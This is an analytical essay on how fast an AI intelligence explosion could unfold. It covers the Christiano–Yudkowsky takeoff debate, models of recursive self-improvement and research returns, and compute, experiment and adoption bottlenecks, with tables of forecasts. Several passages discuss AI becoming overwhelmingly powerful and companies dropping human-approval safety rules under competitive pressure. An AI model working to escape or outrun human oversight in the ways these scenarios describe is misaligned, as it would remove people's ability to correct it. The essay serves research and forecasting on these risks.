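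Suppose human researchers contribute 1 unit of progress every year, while AI's contribution doubles each year, from half a unit to 1, 2, 4 and 8. Total progress goes from 1.5 units a year to 2, 3, 5 and 9. It grows by 33 per cent in the year before AI's contribution matches that of humans and by 50 per cent in the year after, so the curve bends upwards at the crossover but doesn't jump.

This example leaves out the feedback that would make AI's contribution grow faster once AI was doing most of the research. Christiano's own illustration includes it. Once AI has made the whole field twice as fast, he said, doubling the speed again might take six months, and the next doubling three. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the field will be moving 32 times as fast as it would without AI after about 11 months, and the infinite series of doublings will take 12 months in total.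 Progress becomes explosive, but people have about a year between the first clear doubling and the end of the series.

Christiano based his figure of about a year on how long AI systems take to double their impact. He assumed that this rate would be similar at the crossover unless research spending was growing much faster by then. A year is far longer than a weekend but well short of the four years in his test for a slow takeoff. In a 2022 discussion with Soares, he acknowledged that such estimates give a reasonable probability to a fast takeoff as his test defines it, but a very low probability to one that lasts weeks or happens inside a small team. The crossover argument is therefore much better evidence against the classic scenario than for a slow takeoff.

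Christiano compared the crossover to the moment when human culture overtook biological evolution, which must have happened when culture was changing about as fast as evolution. Yudkowsky asked when in our ancestors' history that had been. He also doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress, since he didn't know what the vertical axis of the graph would be. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the compute needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky thought this would be cool to measure but not obviously relevant. Economists who study the feedback loop have since based their estimates on much the same measure.

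The argument also assumes that AI will not be far better at AI research than at other work. If it were, it could improve rapidly before it was much use for anything else. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky's earlier writing described an AI with something like a special sense for computer code, which people lack. Christiano replied that real code-writing systems learn to program in the same styles and with the same tools as people. He guessed that AI would become superhuman at 15 to 60 per cent of tasks before it became superhuman at AI research, though he called these numbers made up. He expected that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing about $1 trillion a year in other fields.

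One commenter doubted that AI's contribution to research would grow smoothly. Language models improve steadily overall as they get larger, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. The first model able to combine two fields into a useful paper might produce five good ideas when no earlier model had produced even half of one. It might make AI 100 times as efficient by combining neuroscience, chip design and learning theory. Christiano answered that AI will develop such improvements slightly faster than people before it develops them radically faster, and that he expected efficiency gains of two or perhaps ten times. His answer mostly restates his premise. But research consists of many tasks, and a model that suddenly becomes good at one of them still depends on people or weaker AI for the rest.

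The last step of automation could also be abrupt if people are holding up the process, because removing them might speed it up a great deal at once. Christiano thinks people will be adding only a modest amount by the time they leave the process altogether. Yudkowsky said this did not describe well how horses disappeared from transport or people from Go.

### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky mainly objected that in simple models of self-improvement, smooth inputs don't produce smooth outputs. A nuclear chain reaction dies away if its multiplication factor, the size of each round relative to the last, is 0.999, but grows if it is 1.001. For AI, the corresponding factor, k, is the number of further improvements each improvement lets the AI find. If k rises slightly above 1, AI that was mediocre at improving itself could become great at it with hardly any change in its design.

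He added that "before" can mean only a very short time before. Over 10,000 years, a very short time in evolution, humans went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI. He also described how AI's contribution could jump at the crossover. Once somebody has a working artificial brain, a hundred times as many processors could run a brain a hundred times larger, and some of its thoughts could be 10,000 times as fast. That might be more brainpower than people had put into designing it.

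The simple model supports Christiano's argument in one respect. While k is below 1, each improvement that people make leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) improvements. That is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. If k rises slowly, AI will multiply researchers' results tenfold before the process can sustain itself, and people in the field would notice. They would get no such warning only if a single innovation took k from well below 1 to well above it, which is how Christiano understood the view he was arguing against.

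His other answer was that k leaves out time. Even very weak systems can have a k above 1, he wrote, so the interesting question is how long a system takes to make each kind of improvement. Nuclear reactions are abrupt because each round takes a tiny fraction of a second. If each round of AI development takes six months, the effect of an improvement takes almost 350 years to double at a factor of 1.001, nearly four years at 1.1, and six months at 2. A strong enough reaction would therefore still be very fast.

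Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same limit with a fuller model. He defines a reproduction number, R, which compares how much each gain in AI's research ability speeds up later research with how much harder it makes the next gain. Only part of the speed-up counts, because some AI-generated ideas fail in testing or never reach the next system. When R is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. But if an improvement takes time τ to lead to better research, the growth rate of these gains can't exceed ln(R)/τ, however much research a laboratory does. The speed of progress doesn't jump when R passes 1, so a self-amplifying process can at first look like ordinary acceleration.

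This weakens the analogy with a nuclear pile, but a laboratory could still cross the threshold without noticing. Fast progress doesn't prove that anyone has crossed it, since more money and compute also speed up progress. Burtsev also finds that AI development as a whole can be self-amplifying when no single laboratory is. For example, two identical laboratories that each have an R of 0.6 from their own work, and another 0.5 from the other's discoveries, would together have an R of 1.1. An intelligence explosion of this kind would not be local, which is closer to what Hanson expected than to the classic scenario.

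Burtsev then ran the model with different strengths of feedback. He set the time to AGI without feedback at 24 years, to fit expert surveys, and assumed that improvements take six months to lead to better research.

| Strength of feedback | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 (R never reaches 1) | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
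| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose these feedback strengths to illustrate the range of behaviour, and nobody has measured the real one. Across his runs, feedback shortens the time to AGI by a factor of about five at most, but it cuts the time from AGI to superintelligence from 72 years to less than six months. In the three runs where R rises above 1, it later falls back below 1 because he assumes that each research paradigm has a limit and that progress gets harder near it.

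Yudkowsky's side has come to rely less on self-improvement. In the 2022 discussion, Soares guessed that he or Yudkowsky had earlier mixed up the self-improvement threshold with other thresholds, such as the one humans crossed and chimpanzees didn't. He still expected sudden leaps, and expected self-improvement to make them larger. But he thought self-improvement might be easier in a cleanly designed mind than in a huge, opaque neural network, and so might not matter until after the most dangerous period. Someone who agrees with Soares can accept everything in Burtsev's model and still expect a fast takeoff.

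### How the return to research sets the pace

The feedback depends on two opposing effects. Better AI does more research, but the easiest discoveries come first, so each further gain takes more work. The *research return*, r, measures the balance between these effects as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much the same computers can do with it. Assume that the amount of compute is fixed and that AI does all the research. The pace follows in three steps:

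1. By the definition of r, reaching level S takes a total amount of research proportional to S^(1/r). The next doubling also takes an amount proportional to S^(1/r).
2. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. The research done each month is therefore proportional to S.
3. The time for the next doubling is the work divided by the speed, which is proportional to S^(1/r − 1).

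Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, and the percentage growth rate of S is proportional to S^(1 − 1/r). As software improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1.

The table starts each path with a first doubling that takes six months.

| r | First five doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
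|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 20 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 27 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. When r is 2, the tenth doubling takes about eight days, and the formula implies infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months, so some limit must end the acceleration. When r is 0.7, progress never stops, but it slows until a single doubling takes years.

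Christiano's sequence of six months and then three looks faster than any of these paths, but he was counting doublings of research speed, not of software level. For any r above 1, each doubling of research speed takes half as long as the last, but r affects how long the first one takes. If the first doubling of software again takes six months, research speed first doubles after about 10 months with an r of 2, and after about four years with an r of 1.1. For research speed to first double in Christiano's six months with an r of 2, the first doubling of software would have to take three and a half months.

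Under this equation, the first ten doublings take 71 months if r is 0.95, just below the threshold, and 52 months if r is 1.05. Growth eventually explodes only in the second case, and that takes about 15 years. A smooth rise in r past 1 would therefore not produce an abrupt takeoff by itself. For that, r has to be well above 1, or research has to be moving very fast when the loop closes.

### From Davidson's model to estimates of r

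Davidson's 2023 framework was an early attempt to calculate the speed of takeoff from all the main inputs to AI progress, including hardware research, software research and growing spending on compute. It has AI take over tasks a few at a time, so the feedback starts long before AI can replace every researcher. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson considers "slow takeoff" the wrong name for the result. The result supports Christiano's view of the shape of progress but doesn't make that progress seem safe.

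In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025), of the research group Forethought, considered the software loop alone. They argued that the returns to software research could be high enough for progress to keep accelerating without more hardware. Training a new system takes months, which could slow the loop, but they replied that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so both could get shorter as software improves. If they are right, the delay τ in Burtsev's model would shrink during an explosion, raising the limit on the explosion's speed.

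Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, added two quantities that r leaves out: how much research speeds up as soon as AI can do all of it, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They thought an explosion would probably fit more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one year.

A reader of that forecast calculated the initial speed-up in software progress it requires. Three years of recent progress amounts to about ten doublings, and the reader assumed that software had supplied half of them. For software alone to produce all ten in a year, it would initially have to progress six times as fast if r is 1, twice as fast if r is 2, and 32 times as fast if r is 0.7. A modest change in r therefore greatly changes the initial speed-up required.

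Nobody knows r that precisely. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The estimates put a lot of probability on values above 1, but the ranges are very wide and include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill think the data have serious problems, because the available measures of research input and output are both very imperfect. They conclude that an explosion is hard to rule out, and they want experiments instead of more estimates from the same records.

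The most recent estimate is very close to the threshold. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency triples every year, meaning that developers need a third as much compute each year to reach the same performance. Staff and computing capacity have also been roughly tripling, so the return is about 1. This is a reasonable first guess, but the companies have not published how they divide their research spending, and the efficiency figure comes from a 2024 study.

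### Has the loop closed?

The equation above assumes that AI does all the research. People still do much of it today, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research effort increases when AI improves. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research group Epoch AI. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a system's score. If r is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research, so progress keeps its pace only if those 4.5 points double the research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 per cent per point.

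Cunningham and colleagues then compare this with what Anthropic has reported. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, its Claude models gained 16 points. In a survey the company published about its Claude Mythos Preview model, its engineers said that using Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9 per cent a point. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, Claude would have had to make research about ten times as productive. The fourfold figure is self-reported, and they think it is very likely too high. It also covers tasks that people do, which are only part of what research needs.

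At 9 per cent a point, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by about half. If people and compute stayed constant, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last, much like the path in the table where r is 0.7. Companies keep adding staff and chips, so AI progress hasn't slowed like that. The feedback is real, but on these figures it can't yet keep up the pace of progress without those additions.

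One reason not to rely too heavily on this result is that 9 per cent is an average over more than a year. Early in 2025, the evidence did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 10 per cent and the last eight produced the rest of the fourfold gain, each recent point would be worth about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect is probably rising, and their model does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

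The other reason is that the threshold depends on r. Published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows differ a great deal, and the same formula gives different answers depending on which estimate is used. Each case here assumes that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
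| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

Concluding from the highest estimate that 9 per cent is already enough would probably be a mistake, because research effort may have grown much faster than threefold lately, and faster growth in effort means a lower r and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Still, the calculation can't settle whether the loop has closed, because its answer changes between reasonable inputs. Two of its authors work at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says a rapid and extended acceleration can't be ruled out.

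Other measurements suggest that AI's contribution is growing, though most come from the companies that sell the systems. Cunningham and colleagues collect several:

- Anthropic reports that the lines of code its engineers add each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Models from 2025 had done better half the time.
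- Technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. These figures are also self-reported, but METR does not sell AI.
- In the companies' own tests, models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems.

None of these measures how fast AI itself is improving. Engineers can add eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and a better decision about one experiment may save a week or no time at all. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish direct figures, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced. Randomised trials could also show how much each new model adds to research. Until somebody runs them, the central number in the debate will come largely from engineers' reports of their own productivity.

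Claims that recursive self-improvement has begun also need care, because people use the term differently. METR found that some mean any feedback from AI to AI development, others mean feedback strong enough for growth to keep accelerating, and others mean AI that improves itself with no human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses the last definition. The company says it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which speeds up its work, but that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people. By the broadest definition, recursive self-improvement began years ago. Christiano's crossover point is somewhere between the broadest and strictest definitions, since it requires AI to match the human contribution but not to replace it.

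### Accelerations that stay narrow or run out

Even if the loop sustains itself, it may not do so for long. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts," in which AI speeds up only part of the research. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI nearly eliminates the compute that process needs, the total falls by less than half. Some processes are also near a natural limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. A spurt like this could look like the start of an intelligence explosion and then stall until AI can improve the other parts.

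Revenue could keep the loop going longer. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this feedback adds to the software loop, so together they can sustain an acceleration even if neither could alone. They leave the revenue feedback out of their calibration partly because it works more slowly. It also depends on customers and the wider economy, where other people would notice it, so an explosion that needed it would look more like the one Christiano describes.

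A narrow acceleration would be harder to notice. AI may improve fastest at work that a computer can check automatically, such as optimising code or proving theorems, and the software loop needs little else. Algorithms could then improve faster and faster while AI remained mediocre at most other jobs and world output stayed near its old trend. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. In one scenario they describe, a system optimising only for benchmark scores might find a way for AI to learn from very few examples while in use, and narrow progress would quickly become broad. The economy would then have had little of the four-year run-up that Christiano predicts, even though progress inside the laboratories had been accelerating for some time.

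## Limits from compute, experiments and adoption

Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts that end because some part of the research doesn't speed up. Several critics go further than Christiano and think such bottlenecks will keep an intelligence explosion gradual or prevent it altogether. They point to chips, experiments, data, and the time businesses and governments take to change.

### When part of the work stays slow

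Suppose AI makes a share f of the work instantaneous while the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then goes at most

1 / (1 − f)

times as fast, a result that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. If a project consists of 90 days of programming and 10 days of waiting for an experiment, instant programming cuts it from 100 days to 10 and makes it ten times as fast. The limit is 2 when half the work becomes instantaneous, and 100 when 99 per cent does.

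A lot of automation can have a modest effect, partly because the work that isn't automated still takes as long. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that by May 2026 AI was writing over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic approved. But if programming takes up a third of a research project, doing all of it instantly makes the project only 1.5 times as fast.

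The formula is the most restrictive case, because it assumes that more of one kind of work can never make up for less of another. In practice, a researcher with time to supervise only ten experiments can get more out of them if AI has prepared each one thoroughly. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions. Between zero and 1 they are complements, so a shortage of one limits output however much there is of the other. Above 1 they are substitutes, and enough of one can replace the other.

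Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research in which people always keep some of the tasks and concentrate on those. If AI labour for the other tasks, a share f of the total, were unlimited, research could go at most (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times as fast, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is zero, this reduces to the simple formula, 1/(1 − f). Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, taken from a model of automation by Epoch AI, which makes the limit much higher than the simple formula does.

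| Share of tasks automated | Limit if σ = 0 | Limit if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

An explosion therefore doesn't require AI to do everything, provided that the human share of the work shrinks fast enough. Tadepalli estimates this rate using METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. He calculates from the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work people still do. On his central figures, the human share is shrinking more than three times as fast as an explosion requires.

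Automation alone isn't enough in this model, because the same chips would have to cover more and more tasks. AI also has to become able to run on less compute, and Tadepalli's central estimate of the return to research on this is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. When he draws all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, an explosion occurs in 49 per cent of cases. He warns that this is not a probability, since the data are noisy and mostly historical. In another 37 per cent of cases, the only obstacle is that the compute needed to run AI doesn't fall quickly enough, and in 7 per cent it is the remaining human tasks.

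These figures suggest that the tasks left to people slow progress less than the simple formula implies. But Tadepalli measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes, and his data come from 96 tasks, mostly in software. If people are left with judging which problems are worth working on, the difficulty of that work may have little to do with how long it takes. He also leaves out researchers' need for chips to run experiments, which many critics consider the main obstacle.

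### Chips and researchers

Adding AI researchers does not add chips for their experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day's research work. Once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, the company could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. But researchers have to test a new training method to know whether it works, and testing takes chips. If 20 million researchers could run only as many experiments as a few thousand do now, they would spend most of their time waiting to run them.

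Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes this objection precise by calculating how fast AI software could improve if research labour grew without limit and compute stayed fixed. The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If labour and compute have equal weight in the formula for research output, the maximum speed is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times today's.

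| Elasticity between labour and compute | Maximum speed of software progress |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no maximum |

Critics at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same figure applied to AI research, AI progress could reach at most five or six times its present speed. Even that speed would not last, because later discoveries take more experiments than earlier ones.

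In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute for AI, using data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

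Whitfill and Wu then considered that a useful experiment might have to be nearly as large as the systems a company is building. Those systems grew faster than compute got cheaper, so experiments of that size became more expensive. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10 when they counted such experiments instead of raw compute. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then need discoveries to get easier as the field advances, which they find implausible.

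Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, even though that number is one of the two inputs they are studying. The first estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently in one of their checks, which changes the result from substitutes to complements.

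Forethought's most direct reply to the compute objection is that researchers need experiments rather than chips themselves. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on AI of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest systems matter, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those. But training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, and algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection, but it isn't conclusive, because the number of researchers was also growing quickly and may have hidden a slowdown.

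Smarter researchers may also choose better experiments. Estimates from manufacturing measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. Better researchers can test an idea on a small model, stop a failing run early, or see that an experiment isn't worth running. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems are already better than human experts in some situations at predicting which research ideas will work.

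Small experiments can mislead, though. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of compute but fairly small ones with little. Chan and colleagues note that past software progress may therefore have depended heavily on growing compute, in which case estimates of the research return r would be too high for a period of fixed compute.

Forethought considers it implausible that the maximum speed of progress is less than ten times today's. It expects compute to slow an explosion seriously only after AI research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. It tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone could, within a year, improve training as much as 100,000 times more compute would. These figures come mostly from reasoning about what abundant researchers could do and from asking people in the field. Chan and colleagues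 call the evidence on compute mixed. In a note that METR (2026) published, two members of Cunningham's group found the evidence for each proposed bottleneck less than overwhelming.

The compute objection is a strong argument against an explosion over a weekend, but a much weaker one against an explosion that takes a year or two. If software progress were limited to six times today's speed, the first year could still bring up to six years' worth of progress at today's pace.

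### The time each generation takes

Training a leading AI system can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the *generation time*, and notes that the usual equations ignore it because they treat improvement as continuous. If each generation takes three months, there can be only four in a year, however intelligent the AI becomes. Growth could reach infinity at a fixed date, as some of the formulas imply, only if the generation time shrank towards zero, which Ord thinks highly unlikely.

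His argument limits the number of AI generations in a year but not how much each one improves. If every generation were ten times as capable as the last on some measure, four generations would still give a 10,000-fold gain. Ord also warns that larger jumps between releases would leave society no chance to learn from AI of intermediate power. Slow training could therefore lengthen a takeoff while making each step more abrupt. Companies might avoid part of the delay by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how far that can go.

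Ord expects any explosion to level off eventually. It might stop at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, well short of the highest intelligence that physics allows.

The philosopher David Thorstad has combined limits like these into a general case against the *singularity hypothesis*, the claim that self-improving AI will go through a sustained period of accelerating growth and end up vastly more intelligent than people. He argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up all the others, and that physical resources are limited. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

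The point about chess is the weakest, because linear gains in Elo ratings, as in AlphaGo's case, are exponential gains in the odds of winning. The point about ideas is right, but the research return r already includes it, and estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold. Thorstad's point about the burden of proof is stronger, since nobody has shown that r would stay above 1 for as long as the hypothesis requires. But a dangerous takeoff doesn't require the full hypothesis. An acceleration that ended after a year could still leave one company with millions of AI workers as good as its best people, and Thorstad's arguments do little to rule that out.

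### Learning from the world outside

An AI that improves itself inside a data centre might get better only at things it can practise there. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) bases his argument on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but expects this to produce systems that score ever higher on tests without becoming much better at curing diseases or running companies.

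Reed's argument starts from the claim that AI systems become good at what they get to practise. The internet contains the code that programmers write, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice, so training on it resembles teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. More efficient learning can't help if the relevant data don't exist. He argues that simulation can't replace the missing data either, because the AI researchers would have no way to check a simulation of something they don't yet understand, and because facts such as what customers will buy don't exist until somebody offers them a product.

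Programming is one example of the gap between how AI performs on tests and how it performs in real work. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the AI solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular programming test.

Reed considers the objection that an AI could learn everything else very quickly after it left the data centre. He doubts that AI researchers could perfect such a learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Humans are some evidence against him, since they mastered nuclear physics with brains that hadn't evolved for it, but physicists still needed a century of experiments to discover it.

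A commenter on the essay replied that companies will keep deploying AI in industries where doing so is easy, and that data from those industries may be enough for AI to start handling unfamiliar tasks. Neural networks sometimes switch abruptly from memorising examples to learning the general rule, so this ability could appear suddenly.

The best reply is that some important fields don't need the outside world. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can change a training method, see the result and learn from it, all on a computer. Reed treats programming as an exception to his argument, and hacking is also largely digital. His objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that a closed laboratory would produce new medicines or better factories within months, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI research and cyberattack could advance much faster than everything else.

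If Reed is right about most other fields, companies will have to spread AI through the economy to make it superhuman in those fields. Christiano predicts a similar order of events, although Reed's argument for it is different.

### Weak links in the economy

World output depends on many tasks that are hard to automate. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat these tasks as *weak links*. An economy needs all its tasks, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited.

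Jones and Tonetti first studied how automation has affected growth in the United States. Automation raises productivity by moving tasks from people to machines, which have improved faster than people by at least 5 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, almost all the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

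They then let automation continue, in research as well as in the production of goods. Growth speeds up slowly, for at least 75 years, and reaches 5 per cent a year or more in every scenario. By 2040, output is only 4 per cent higher than it would have been without the acceleration, and by 2060 it is 19 per cent higher. Over the first twenty years, the gain averages about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. Christiano's four-year doubling requires growth of 19 per cent a year.

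The model has three possible outcomes. In the first, machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite in finite time. In the second, people always do a few tasks, and long-run growth falls back to the slow rate at which people improve. In the third, which lies between these, owners of machines receive a constant share of income. All three look very similar for the next 75 years, so decades of steady growth would not rule out an explosion.

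Jones and Tonetti describe their results as very preliminary, partly because they estimated how many tasks machines had taken over by asking ChatGPT. A more basic problem is that they calibrate future automation on the past. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. In one of its simulations, AI automates all of software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years.

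Both groups accept that weak links slow growth, and their forecasts differ mainly because they assume different speeds of automation. The historical record supports Jones and Tonetti's assumption, but it comes from a time when people did the inventing. Anyone who already expects AI to take over research within a few years has little reason to accept the dates they forecast.

### Removing the last human step

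Bottlenecks can also make progress more abrupt. Suppose AI does its share of research 1,000 times as fast as people do. When it handles 90 per cent of the work, research moves about 10 times as fast as it did without AI. At 99 per cent it moves 91 times as fast, and automating the last 1 per cent raises that to 1,000 times, an elevenfold increase.

Christiano answers that people will be adding only a little by the time they leave the process, which would smooth the jump. With the same numbers, a laboratory that dropped its people at the 99 per cent stage would work eleven times as fast, so it would gain from dropping them once each result produced without them was worth more than about a tenth of one produced with them. It would probably drop them while AI was still clearly worse at the last step. Research would speed up suddenly, but the quality of the results would fall, so the value of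 the research would rise much more gradually as AI improved.

This answer works if AI can do the last step badly before it can do it well. It fails if a poor attempt is worthless, for example because one wrong decision ruins a three-month training run. It also fails in the case Christiano allowed as an exception, where people stay in the process for reasons other than their usefulness, such as a law, a safety rule or a manager's caution.

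Safety measures could create this situation. A rule that a person must approve each new training method would slow an intelligence explosion for as long as companies obeyed it. If AI kept improving in the meantime, a company that dropped the rule under pressure from a rival would suddenly speed up. The delay may still be worth having, but its benefit depends on how people use the time and whether the rule lasts.

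### Slow adoption and Christiano's order of events

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, and expect the later stages to take decades. Factories, for instance, took about forty years to gain much from electric power because their owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

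That argument is strong for hospitals and factories, but the companies that build AI face few of the same obstacles. Chan and colleagues note that AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, that these companies know their own work better than anyone else's, and that automating it would give them a large advantage over competitors. These companies also use new systems internally before selling them. AI research could therefore change within a year or two, while most other businesses are still deciding what to buy.

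This is also a problem for Christiano, because he expects weaker AI to transform the economy before stronger AI arrives. Suppose businesses need ten years to reorganise around an AI that could double world output, but laboratories need only three to get from that AI to one that could overpower everybody. Output would then hardly rise before the more powerful AI existed, even though a slightly weaker version had come first, as Christiano predicted. Yudkowsky relies on delays of this kind when he predicts that regulation will keep growth near its old rate until the end. Narayanan and Kapoor do not share Yudkowsky's fears, but their evidence for slow adoption supports his case against Christiano.

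Christiano can reply that AI need not spread as slowly as electric motors did. A company might not have to reorganise much if it could rent an AI that does an employee's whole job, and new firms built around AI could take business from old ones that refused to change. That seems plausible for software and office work, but less so for housing, medicine and energy, where permits and construction take years even if AI does the paperwork.

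The effect of a bottleneck on Christiano's forecast therefore depends on where it is. A shortage of chips or experiments slows AI research, which gives the economy more time to change first. Slow adoption by ordinary businesses has the opposite effect, unless it also slows the research. It would slow the research if AI companies needed revenue from customers to buy chips or, as Reed believes, needed to learn from customers' problems.

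## What each side predicted and what happened

Bottlenecks in research and slow adoption by businesses push Christiano's forecast in opposite directions, so it helps to look at what has happened since he and Yudkowsky argued about it. In the autumn of 2021 they spent hours looking for forecasts on which they clearly differed. Early in 2022 Christiano published the terms of the clearest disagreement they had found, which was about a mathematics contest. Many of the statements they made can now be tested.

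### The forecasts of 2021

Most of the forecasts come from two conversations between Yudkowsky and Christiano that September, one of which also included Cotra. In the table, "the end" means the point when AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

| Subject | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants | Poor at first, a little better each year, and a large help to programmers well before the end | Various jumps in ability; neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two would surprise him much |
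| Crossing the human range | Slow on many tasks, taking years but not decades | Faster each time, as with Go after chess |
| Spending | Hundreds of billions of dollars at Google on automating AI research, and about $10 trillion on the whole project | Some surprise if AGI attracts more money than a leading chip factory |
| Methods | Larger models, perhaps with a different training objective, reach human level | Language models need a big change in design first |
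| World output | Very likely to grow by 10 per cent in some year before the end | Little effect, because of regulation and slow adoption |

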